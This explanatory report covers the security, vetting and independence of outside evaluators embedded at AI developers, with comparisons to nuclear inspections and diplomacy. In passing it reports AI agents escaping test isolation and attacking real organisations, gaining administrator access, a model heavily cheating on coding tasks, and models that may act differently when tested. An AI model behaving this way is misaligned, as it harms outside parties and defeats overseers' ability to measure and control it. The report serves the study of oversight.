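# Security and access control for outside AI evaluators working on a developer's premises

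## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, and whose security they depend on

An embedded evaluator is a person from an outside organisation who examines an AI developer from inside its offices and internal systems. Embedded evaluators typically have a desk in the company's building, work on a company-owned computer, read internal records and talk to the people who train and test the models. OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting them in the second half of 2026, after a series of incidents in which the companies' AI systems got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

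Both companies announced a goal of employee-level access, which means access to offices, tools, documents and staff comparable to that of the host's own employees doing similar work. The host is the party on whose premises the evaluation takes place. In practice the arrangements vary a lot. One lasted three weeks and covered a single safety system, while another has no end date. In all of them, the host controls the doors, the network and the guards, and the evaluators have to work within that security.

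### Testing from outside, and where it fell short

Most outside evaluation is still done remotely. Shortly before release, a developer gives evaluators access to a nearly finished model, and they send it questions or tasks and study the responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some of these tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. Evaluators have little time for this work. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

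The testers had to ask about what they could not see. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied in part on the company's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The scores also became harder to interpret. METR later gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks and estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR considered none of its figures robust.

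The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI was running on AI agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An outside evaluator with access only to released models would not have been able to test it.

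Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) turns this into a general case. Apollo, an evaluation group, gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough:

- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and nobody can learn that by putting questions to the model.
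- Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But the first two points don't depend on Apollo's word, because OpenAI's own account of the prototype supports them. The third is a weaker argument for working on the developer's premises, because a model that can recognize a test can do so wherever the evaluator works. However, an evaluator inside the company can also read records of what the model did when nobody was testing it.

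Developers publish long reports on their own models, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### From July to December 2026

The first arrangements came before the public promises. On 21 July, OpenAI let in one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, for a pilot review of its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the review ran until 11 August and that the two groups did not make it public until 22 October.

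In a second, overlapping review, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had planned a single visit, from 29 to 31 July, but invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August to fill gaps in the data. METR published the findings on 26 August.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down. As a first step, he proposed that every leading developer take in outside evaluators permanently, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. They would check that Anthropic keeps to its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess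 models during training, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access" (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times).

Later that month Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it already did business with. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, leads the work (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

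Anthropic took a larger step on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA reported. OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It calls their staff "embedded assessors". These are pilots with limited scope. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Several safety researchers complained that this fell far short of Altman's pledge. In a statement carried by WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen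 the relationships over time.

By early December Amodei had written a second essay, which listed embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in any AI legislation. In a commentary on it, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks neither company has so far given evaluators the full access it announced, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

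### Two kinds of security

The word "security" covers two different things in these arrangements, and they can pull against each other.

One purpose of security is to protect the developer from the evaluator. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can also do as much damage, through carelessness or because someone has stolen the evaluator's password. Badge readers, restricted accounts and company laptops are meant to reduce these risks, and a developer would be reckless to let outsiders in without them.

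The other is protecting the evaluator. This covers the evaluator's physical safety and notes, the identities of employees who speak frankly, and the freedom to report what the evidence shows. The danger comes both from outsiders, such as a stranger with a grudge or a foreign intelligence service, and from the developer, which has an interest in what the report will contain.

If an employee mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week and the evaluator records this on a company laptop, the note cannot easily leave the building, which is what the developer wants. But the employee's boss may be able to read it, because whoever administers a laptop can usually copy its files and log what its user opens and writes, and the administrator works for the boss. A guard at the front door protects both evaluators and staff from violent strangers, and his work creates a conflict only when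 he records whom the evaluator came to see.

Evaluators can feel pressure over what they report even without being threatened, because they need access to do their work and the companies decide whether to grant it. In a footnote to its August report, METR acknowledged that a critical account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this worry had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction (the removal of information at the host's request), but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

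### One working day

The evaluator's day described below shows how much the host controls. It is a composite of what evaluators have reported from both companies.

The company controls whether an outside evaluator gets in, through its reception or badge system, and can record when she does. During the pilot review at OpenAI, someone accompanied both researchers while they were on site. The company also picks the room where the evaluator works, and so who sits within earshot.

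METR's researchers at Anthropic use laptops that Anthropic issued, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the OpenAI devices in the pilot "never left the premises".

Once the evaluator logs in, her account determines what she can see. The team that studied the Hugging Face attack could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so it requested data and OpenAI's staff assembled the datasets. The first contained about 285 records of agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. The team could not access the prototype at the centre of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

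OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work. The three people had far too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model's filters against hacking requests interfered with this work at first, and OpenAI gave the team a version without them. OpenAI also limited the team to processing 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit, and raised the limit to 180 million and then 400 million on later visits.

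An outside evaluator will eventually want to talk to the developer's employees. The August team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Under the November terms, WXPR reported, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

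What an outside evaluator can take away from the premises also depends on the developer. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

None of this is evidence of bad faith. METR described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming, and OpenAI provided more data and computing capacity when the team asked. But the team depended on OpenAI's approval at every step.

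### Can examiners rely on it?

There is a decent case that outside evaluators can rely on security run by the developer they are evaluating. The developer already has guards, badge systems and security staff, and it has strong reasons of its own to keep thieves away from its models. Evaluation groups are small, and six people working in someone else's office cannot build their own security system.

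Relying on the host can still fail in two ways. The host may misuse its control, to read notes or find out who talked, or it may be honest but not in control of its own systems. The July incident illustrates the second risk. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator permissions on a cluster of computers running the software that they had turned into their message board. On 20 July, OpenAI made the copy of the messages that METR studied, so METR was relying on records from a system that the agents it was investigating had broken into. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but it could not rule this out.

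States and regulators have faced versions of this problem for decades, and their solutions offer a standard of comparison:

- Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), a state may not enter a foreign embassy without consent, arrest its diplomats or seize their papers, and it must also protect the embassy and its diplomats from attack.
- Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, partly with cameras and seals that its inspectors leave behind in the plants.
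- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), international inspectors visit industrial and military sites, where the host may in some cases shield sensitive items if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' questions.
- Under the INF Treaty (1987), which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory for up to thirteen years.
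- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at the country's operating nuclear power plants, where they work full time.
- American bank supervisors keep teams of examiners assigned to the largest banks all year round.

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of settled procedure, while Anthropic got six people. The arrangements also differ legally, because a statute requires banks to admit examiners, while METR's researchers work at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement.

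## What a developer guards against when it lets evaluators in

AI developers admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, so they can refuse any access they think puts them at too much risk. They worry mainly about losing what makes their models valuable. Part of that value is in the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The rest is know-how, such as which data a company trains on and how it filters that data.

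*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) details what could go wrong. The authors wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which held three online workshops between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI developers. Google supported the project, though the authors say their views are not necessarily Google's.

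The resulting categories cover only what an evaluator's access could do to a developer, not what a developer could do to an evaluator. Hurel and colleagues finished their work before the first evaluators moved into OpenAI's offices, so they deal with accounts and data rather than building access and workspaces.

### Seven risks

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another one on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models.
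- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the data centres where Google trains its AI.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by slipping corrupted examples into its training data, and the change affects everybody who uses it afterwards.
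- Safety bypass: someone gets an unaltered model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They may word a request cleverly (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a document that the model reads (a prompt injection).
- Accidental exposure: someone lets sensitive material out by mistake. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.
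- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's password or digital key. Google reported in August 2025 that hackers had used stolen keys from a sales chatbot to copy large volumes of its customers' data.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's account stays open after the work ends, and an attacker uses it.

They add weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome that several of these can lead to.

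The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its examples need not involve evaluators. None of the examples shows an evaluator stealing a model or selling a secret. The LLaMA leak comes closest, and the paper attributes it to errors and inadequate protection. This is little evidence for restricting anyone, but very few outsiders have had deep access to a closed model, so there has been little opportunity for things to go wrong.

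### Black box, grey box, white box

The danger also depends on how much access an evaluator has to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access reveals part of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal activity and test its safety filters separately.

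Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information about the model, and with time, to define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal: topics excluded from training, a list of safety measures, bare statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
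| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: also how the company ran its own tests and configured the model | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Each step up in access makes the evaluation more accurate and gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from word probabilities alone, and white-box access may let someone recover part of the weights. But developers can offer much of this access through an interface on their own servers, so that the weights never leave the premises. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies and unlikely to create significant security risks. They knew of no case in which outsiders had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

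Embedded evaluators don't fit neatly into these levels. The levels describe access to a model, but embedded evaluators spend much of their time studying the company around it. METR's team can use Anthropic's internal systems, but Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can therefore see more than AL3 offers in some respects and less in others.

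### The access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access against each risk in a matrix. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. They call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. Their summary lists six types of access, but the published matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them.

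They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and querying a model and reading evaluation results as the least dangerous overall.

The row on evaluation data and results is the most relevant to embedded evaluators, because they come largely to read such records. Suppose an evaluator opens an internal report which describes a way of wording questions that gets a model to help with a dangerous virus. She needs the report to judge whether the company fixed the problem. But if she copies the wording into an unprotected draft, anyone who obtains the draft can try it. The matrix gives this row one high rating and three medium ones, and a separate table in the RUSI paper lists controls for each risk:

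| Risk and rating | What could go wrong | Technical control | Procedural control | Contractual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure (high) | Sensitive findings or test methods get out | Tools that stop data leaving; secure places to handle them | Security training; a protocol for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents; joint security standards |
| Capability reconstruction (medium) | Results reveal what the model can do and where development is heading | Separate compartments; interfaces limited to the task | Approval by need to know; review of the evaluator's queries | Non-compete clauses; ban on logging data for distillation |
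| Safety bypass (medium) | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences | Isolated systems for fine-tuning | Agreed steps for disclosure; time limits on attack testing | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Credential compromise (medium) | A thief gets into the evaluation systems | Several proofs of identity at login; hardware keys; least privilege | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; a check of the evaluator's security before access |

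Least privilege is the principle that each person gets only the access that the task needs, and only while it needs it.

In the example, the developer would keep the report on a system from which the evaluator cannot export files. She would take security training, and her contract would require her to report a leak. The developer is responsible for every technical control in the table, for approving access on a need-to-know basis, and for reviewing queries. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the remaining controls. Hurel and colleagues assign no control to evaluators alone, although their summary mentions that possibility. The division of responsibility matters because some controls also let the developer see what the evaluator is doing. An employee who reviews her queries for signs of copying will also learn what she suspects.

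The matrix leaves access persistence blank for evaluation results, yet an embedded evaluator's account could easily stay open after she leaves. The table of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk high for anyone who can change a model's internals.

### When testers' own security failed

Developers gained a better argument for demanding security from evaluators on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that also works for OpenAI and Meta. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require a model to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised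 real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the fault may not have been Irregular's alone.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It missed a fourth, from January, and discovered it only after it began assembling transcripts for METR. All four took place in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

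A mistake by one supplier, Irregular, affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August an accident similar to Anthropic's, in which a model broke into a real website because the made-up name of its target happened to match the site's address. Meta also reported an incident that month, which an Irregular spokesperson traced to the issue Anthropic had disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery.

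The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it did not tell them which uses were allowed. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

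Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to turn a test around and that the faults arose in one of its most complex sets of tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that short deadlines suit developers with a release date to meet. Developers may therefore share responsibility for the rush.

After the incidents, developers wanted more say over how testers work. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of a test and when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also review what it expects of testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test, and how they report incidents. Anthropic, which had stopped the affected tests on 23 July, promised stronger monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers, according to BTW Media.

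A commentary in SC Media argues that customers should ask for three further things in their contracts:

- a dated record of the exact set-up of every test run
- notice of any serious fault in a system their tests used, even if it came to light during another customer's test
- the right to have the tester check past runs against that fault

Irregular has promised a public paper on secure testing but gave no date. One critic told The Record that outsiders could not check the firm's account of what it had fixed.

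These failures show that a competent evaluator can run an unsafe test, but they are weaker evidence for restricting an embedded evaluator. The harm fell on outside organisations whose systems the models entered, and the developers did not report losing weights or trade secrets. The RUSI matrix covers only risks that people cause or make worse, so it has no column for this kind of accident. An evaluator who works on the developer's own systems also depends on the developer to configure the network correctly, and the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's record of doing so is no better.

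### Stolen weights and leaked secrets

Developers often describe their worry as the loss of intellectual property, which lumps together two problems that need different controls.

Because model weights are files, a developer can restrict access to them. It can keep them on its own servers, log every session and block exports. It can also run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without revealing them to the user. These measures do little to limit an evaluation. Someone checking whether a monitoring system works doesn't need a copy of the weights, and an evaluator studying a model's internal activity can often do so through an interface.

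Evaluators can leave with trade secrets in their memory, even if the developer blocks exports. An evaluator who learns how one company prepares its training data still knows it when visiting the next, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may pass on such knowledge without meaning to. The developer can show evaluators less, bind them by contract or restrict where else they work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October included having employees observe the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

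Controls on secrets can seriously weaken an evaluation, because the secret may also be the evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic, for example, withholds model architecture from METR, and it has a real reason to do so because a rival would want that information. But if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring that relies on reading the model's reasoning would miss more, and an evaluator who could not see the design might not realise why.

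The two losses also hurt different people. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can strip out its safeguards and use it against anyone, so the public has as much reason as the company to want the weights kept secure. A training trick that leaks to a competitor mostly hurts the company's shareholders, unless the competitor is reckless or a hostile government is behind the leak. The strong case for keeping evaluators away from the weights does not justify keeping them away from documents.

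### How a developer could overuse security

The first recommendation on RUSI's summary page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation." This recommendation is hard to enforce when the developer both applies the security controls and decides whether they are necessary.

A developer can overuse security by defining the evaluators' task narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the forum's member AI developers, says that outside assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. This works for a test with a fixed set of questions but badly for an investigation, because investigators often don't know what they need until they have seen what is there. METR could point out the gaps in OpenAI's first batch of records on the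 Hugging Face attack only after reading them. Under a stricter reading of "necessary", METR could have received no further records.

A developer could also set the entry requirements too high. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, which is reasonable after the summer's accidents. But a large consulting firm can pass an expensive security audit more easily than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, and a company could turn away its sharpest critics on security grounds without mentioning their criticism. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so.

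Redactions are harder to judge from outside, because readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the system or the company's reputation. After the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. CNA reported that the two organizations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI had a good reason for some secrecy, since the full report described ways for agents to escape monitoring. But OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, so that reason is now weaker.

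A developer could even cite the RUSI matrix to justify withholding the records that evaluators come to read, because Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as high for evaluation results. The matrix has no column for what an evaluation loses when the developer refuses access. But to address the risk of exposure, they propose training, secure handling and a duty to report leaks, which only make sense if the evaluator gets the records.

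## Who selects, vets and can remove an evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can give them broad access and still limit what they find. It can invite an organisation with little expertise in the areas where the developer is weak, or turn down the one researcher who knows how monitoring systems tend to fail. It can also remove an evaluator who starts asking about an awkward incident. Readers of the evaluators' report would not notice any of this, because they can't see what a different team would have looked for.

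Developers need some say over who comes in, because evaluators can remember trade secrets after they leave. No company would admit a rival's engineer or someone with a record of leaking. It is hard to give developers this protection without also letting them choose lenient evaluators.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Both companies choose the organisations that evaluate them, and experts told Reuters in October that this made them doubt the evaluators' independence. Researchers had raised the same concern long before the first evaluators began working on site, in an open letter described in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). They asked companies to have independent reviewers handle researchers' applications to test their models, so that the companies would not select their own evaluators.

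Anthropic has at least published criteria. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), an evaluator must be financially and operationally independent of the company it evaluates and have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be well behaved. The remaining criteria, sufficient access and freedom to publish, depend on Anthropic rather than on the evaluator.

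Anthropic also decides how quickly an evaluator advances through its three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic says, plausibly, that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. But SecureBio also knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to promote it.

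OpenAI approves assessor organisations and, according to Mother Jones, in many cases each member of their teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it approved METR's six employees individually.

Some evidence suggests that the companies don't simply pick friendly evaluators. OpenAI signed with METR less than three months after METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and thezvi, who is critical of the terms, calls all four of OpenAI's evaluators good picks. He is more worried about the choice of tasks, because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

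Neither company appears to have published what background checks it runs on evaluators or the grounds on which it can end one person's access. OpenAI may not need such grounds, because it can let an engagement expire. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow Transluce's six-week assessment with a second one in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. Transluce will therefore probably be writing up its first findings while the second assessment is still only intended. A host can also remove its own staff on whom an examination depends. NPR reported that one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

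### Working at two laboratories at once

The proposal to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once is known only from an unnamed source. Reuters' report does not specify whether the ban would apply to individuals or to whole organisations.

METR could easily comply with a ban on individuals by keeping its six people at Anthropic away from OpenAI and sending others there, much as accounting firms use separate teams for competing clients. But a ban on organisations would have prevented METR from signing with OpenAI in November while its team was at Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic announced Accenture would do similar work for other developers, which would also conflict with such a ban. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have imposed a ban on organisations.

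It is probably better for evaluators to work with more than one developer. An evaluator who has seen how two companies monitor their agents can tell one of them that its monitoring is unusually weak. An organisation that worked with only one developer would depend on it entirely, and there are too few qualified groups for every company to have its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight of AI.

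The ban on working at two companies at once would also give only limited protection, because an evaluator could start at the second company the day after leaving the first, with everything she learned fresh in her mind. A waiting period of some months for each person would deal with that, because details of training methods go out of date quickly.

### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture, an association of twelve research organisations published its own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 100 people had signed on publication and more than 200 by mid-October. Its signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also set a minimum for any organisation that embeds evaluators at a frontier AI company,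 meaning one that builds the most advanced models:

- No such company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It takes no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture, which owns Faculty, the lead evaluator, does not meet the condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to bring Claude into large firms, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, they would damage a product their colleagues help to sell.

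Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. The letter permits this as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, and there is no public sign that it does. However, a firm that hopes for another contract may soften its findings even if nobody asks it to. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one such scheme, in which developers would pay into a common assessment fund. A developer could then no longer remove an evaluator by refusing to pay, though it could still disable her account.

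When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence is critical. That is true, but it doesn't explain how Faculty will stay independent while its parent sells Claude. Accenture would also struggle to meet the standard of financial independence that Anthropic set out in October.

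Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), is a harder case. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi. OpenAI does not own Goodfire, so the letter's ban on ownership does not apply, and Goodfire evidently puts some value on staying separate. But if Goodfire's owners expect another offer, they have a reason to keep OpenAI happy, and the offer could amount to a reward that depends on the findings.

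Goodfire's assignment also looks more like a service to OpenAI than an examination of it. Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to monitor training and help fix faults. ITPro reported that their "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some results. The arrangement looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as independent scrutiny. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to this criticism of Goodfire specifically. Reuters reported that in September, two months before signing with Goodfire, OpenAI said in general terms that companies and assessors should disclose conflicts and that assessors should control their own findings.

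The organisations behind the letter have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of them share people and donors, and that they are closely tied to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has paid for much of the research on AI safety. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of a third group, Guidelight, once worked for OpenAI. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which OpenAI picked two months after the letter appeared. The letter's conditions would exclude a large consulting firm and leave more work for the forum's members.

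Shared board members are weaker evidence of bias than a joint sales business, and the letter's conditions make sense whoever wrote them. Still, a ban on commercial ties doesn't remove every incentive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access and tokens, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Nuclear inspectors and the right to refuse

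States have negotiated for decades over who may inspect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the usual procedure in its model safeguards agreement of 1972, known as INFCIRC/153:

1. The IAEA's director general proposes an official to the state in writing and gives the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts.
3. If it accepts, the director general may designate the official as an inspector for that state. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else.
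4. The state may also object later, at any time, and the agency then withdraws the designation.
5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

The state doesn't have to give a reason for rejecting an inspector, but it cannot choose the replacement. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider powers in the states that accept it, also makes it harder for a state to delay an inspector's approval. If the state does not reject an inspector within three months, it is considered to have accepted that person.

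In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this and an earlier withdrawal had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts in uranium enrichment, the activity that most worried other governments. Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The agency's Board called on Iran in June 2024 to reverse the decision, but could not reinstate the inspectors itself.

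The IAEA employs hundreds of inspectors, so it could at least send other people. An AI evaluation group has a much smaller staff. If a developer objected to the only two members of a six-person team who understood its monitoring system, the right to send replacements might be of little use.

### Expelling a diplomat

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives a host even more freedom. The host must approve a new ambassador in advance, but the sending country appoints most of its other embassy staff freely. Under Article 9, however, the host may declare any diplomat persona non grata, or unwelcome, at any time, even before the diplomat arrives, and "without having to explain its decision". The sending country must then recall the diplomat or end their work at the embassy. If it fails to do so within a reasonable period, the host may stop recognising the diplomat as a member of the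 mission.

A state that expels a diplomat still may not arrest him or search his papers as he leaves, and the embassy stays open. Expulsion lets the state remove a suspected spy without proving anything or revealing how it found out. A similar power would suit an AI developer that suspects an evaluator of leaking.

States also use Article 9 against diplomats who have done nothing wrong, and are deterred mostly by fear of retaliation. When Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats in March 2018 over the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, Russia expelled 23 British ones within days. A developer doesn't face this risk because it has no staff stationed at METR who could be sent home. If it could dismiss evaluators without explanation, only bad publicity would deter it, and there would be little of that if the terms kept the dismissal confidential.

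### When the host's suspicion was partly right

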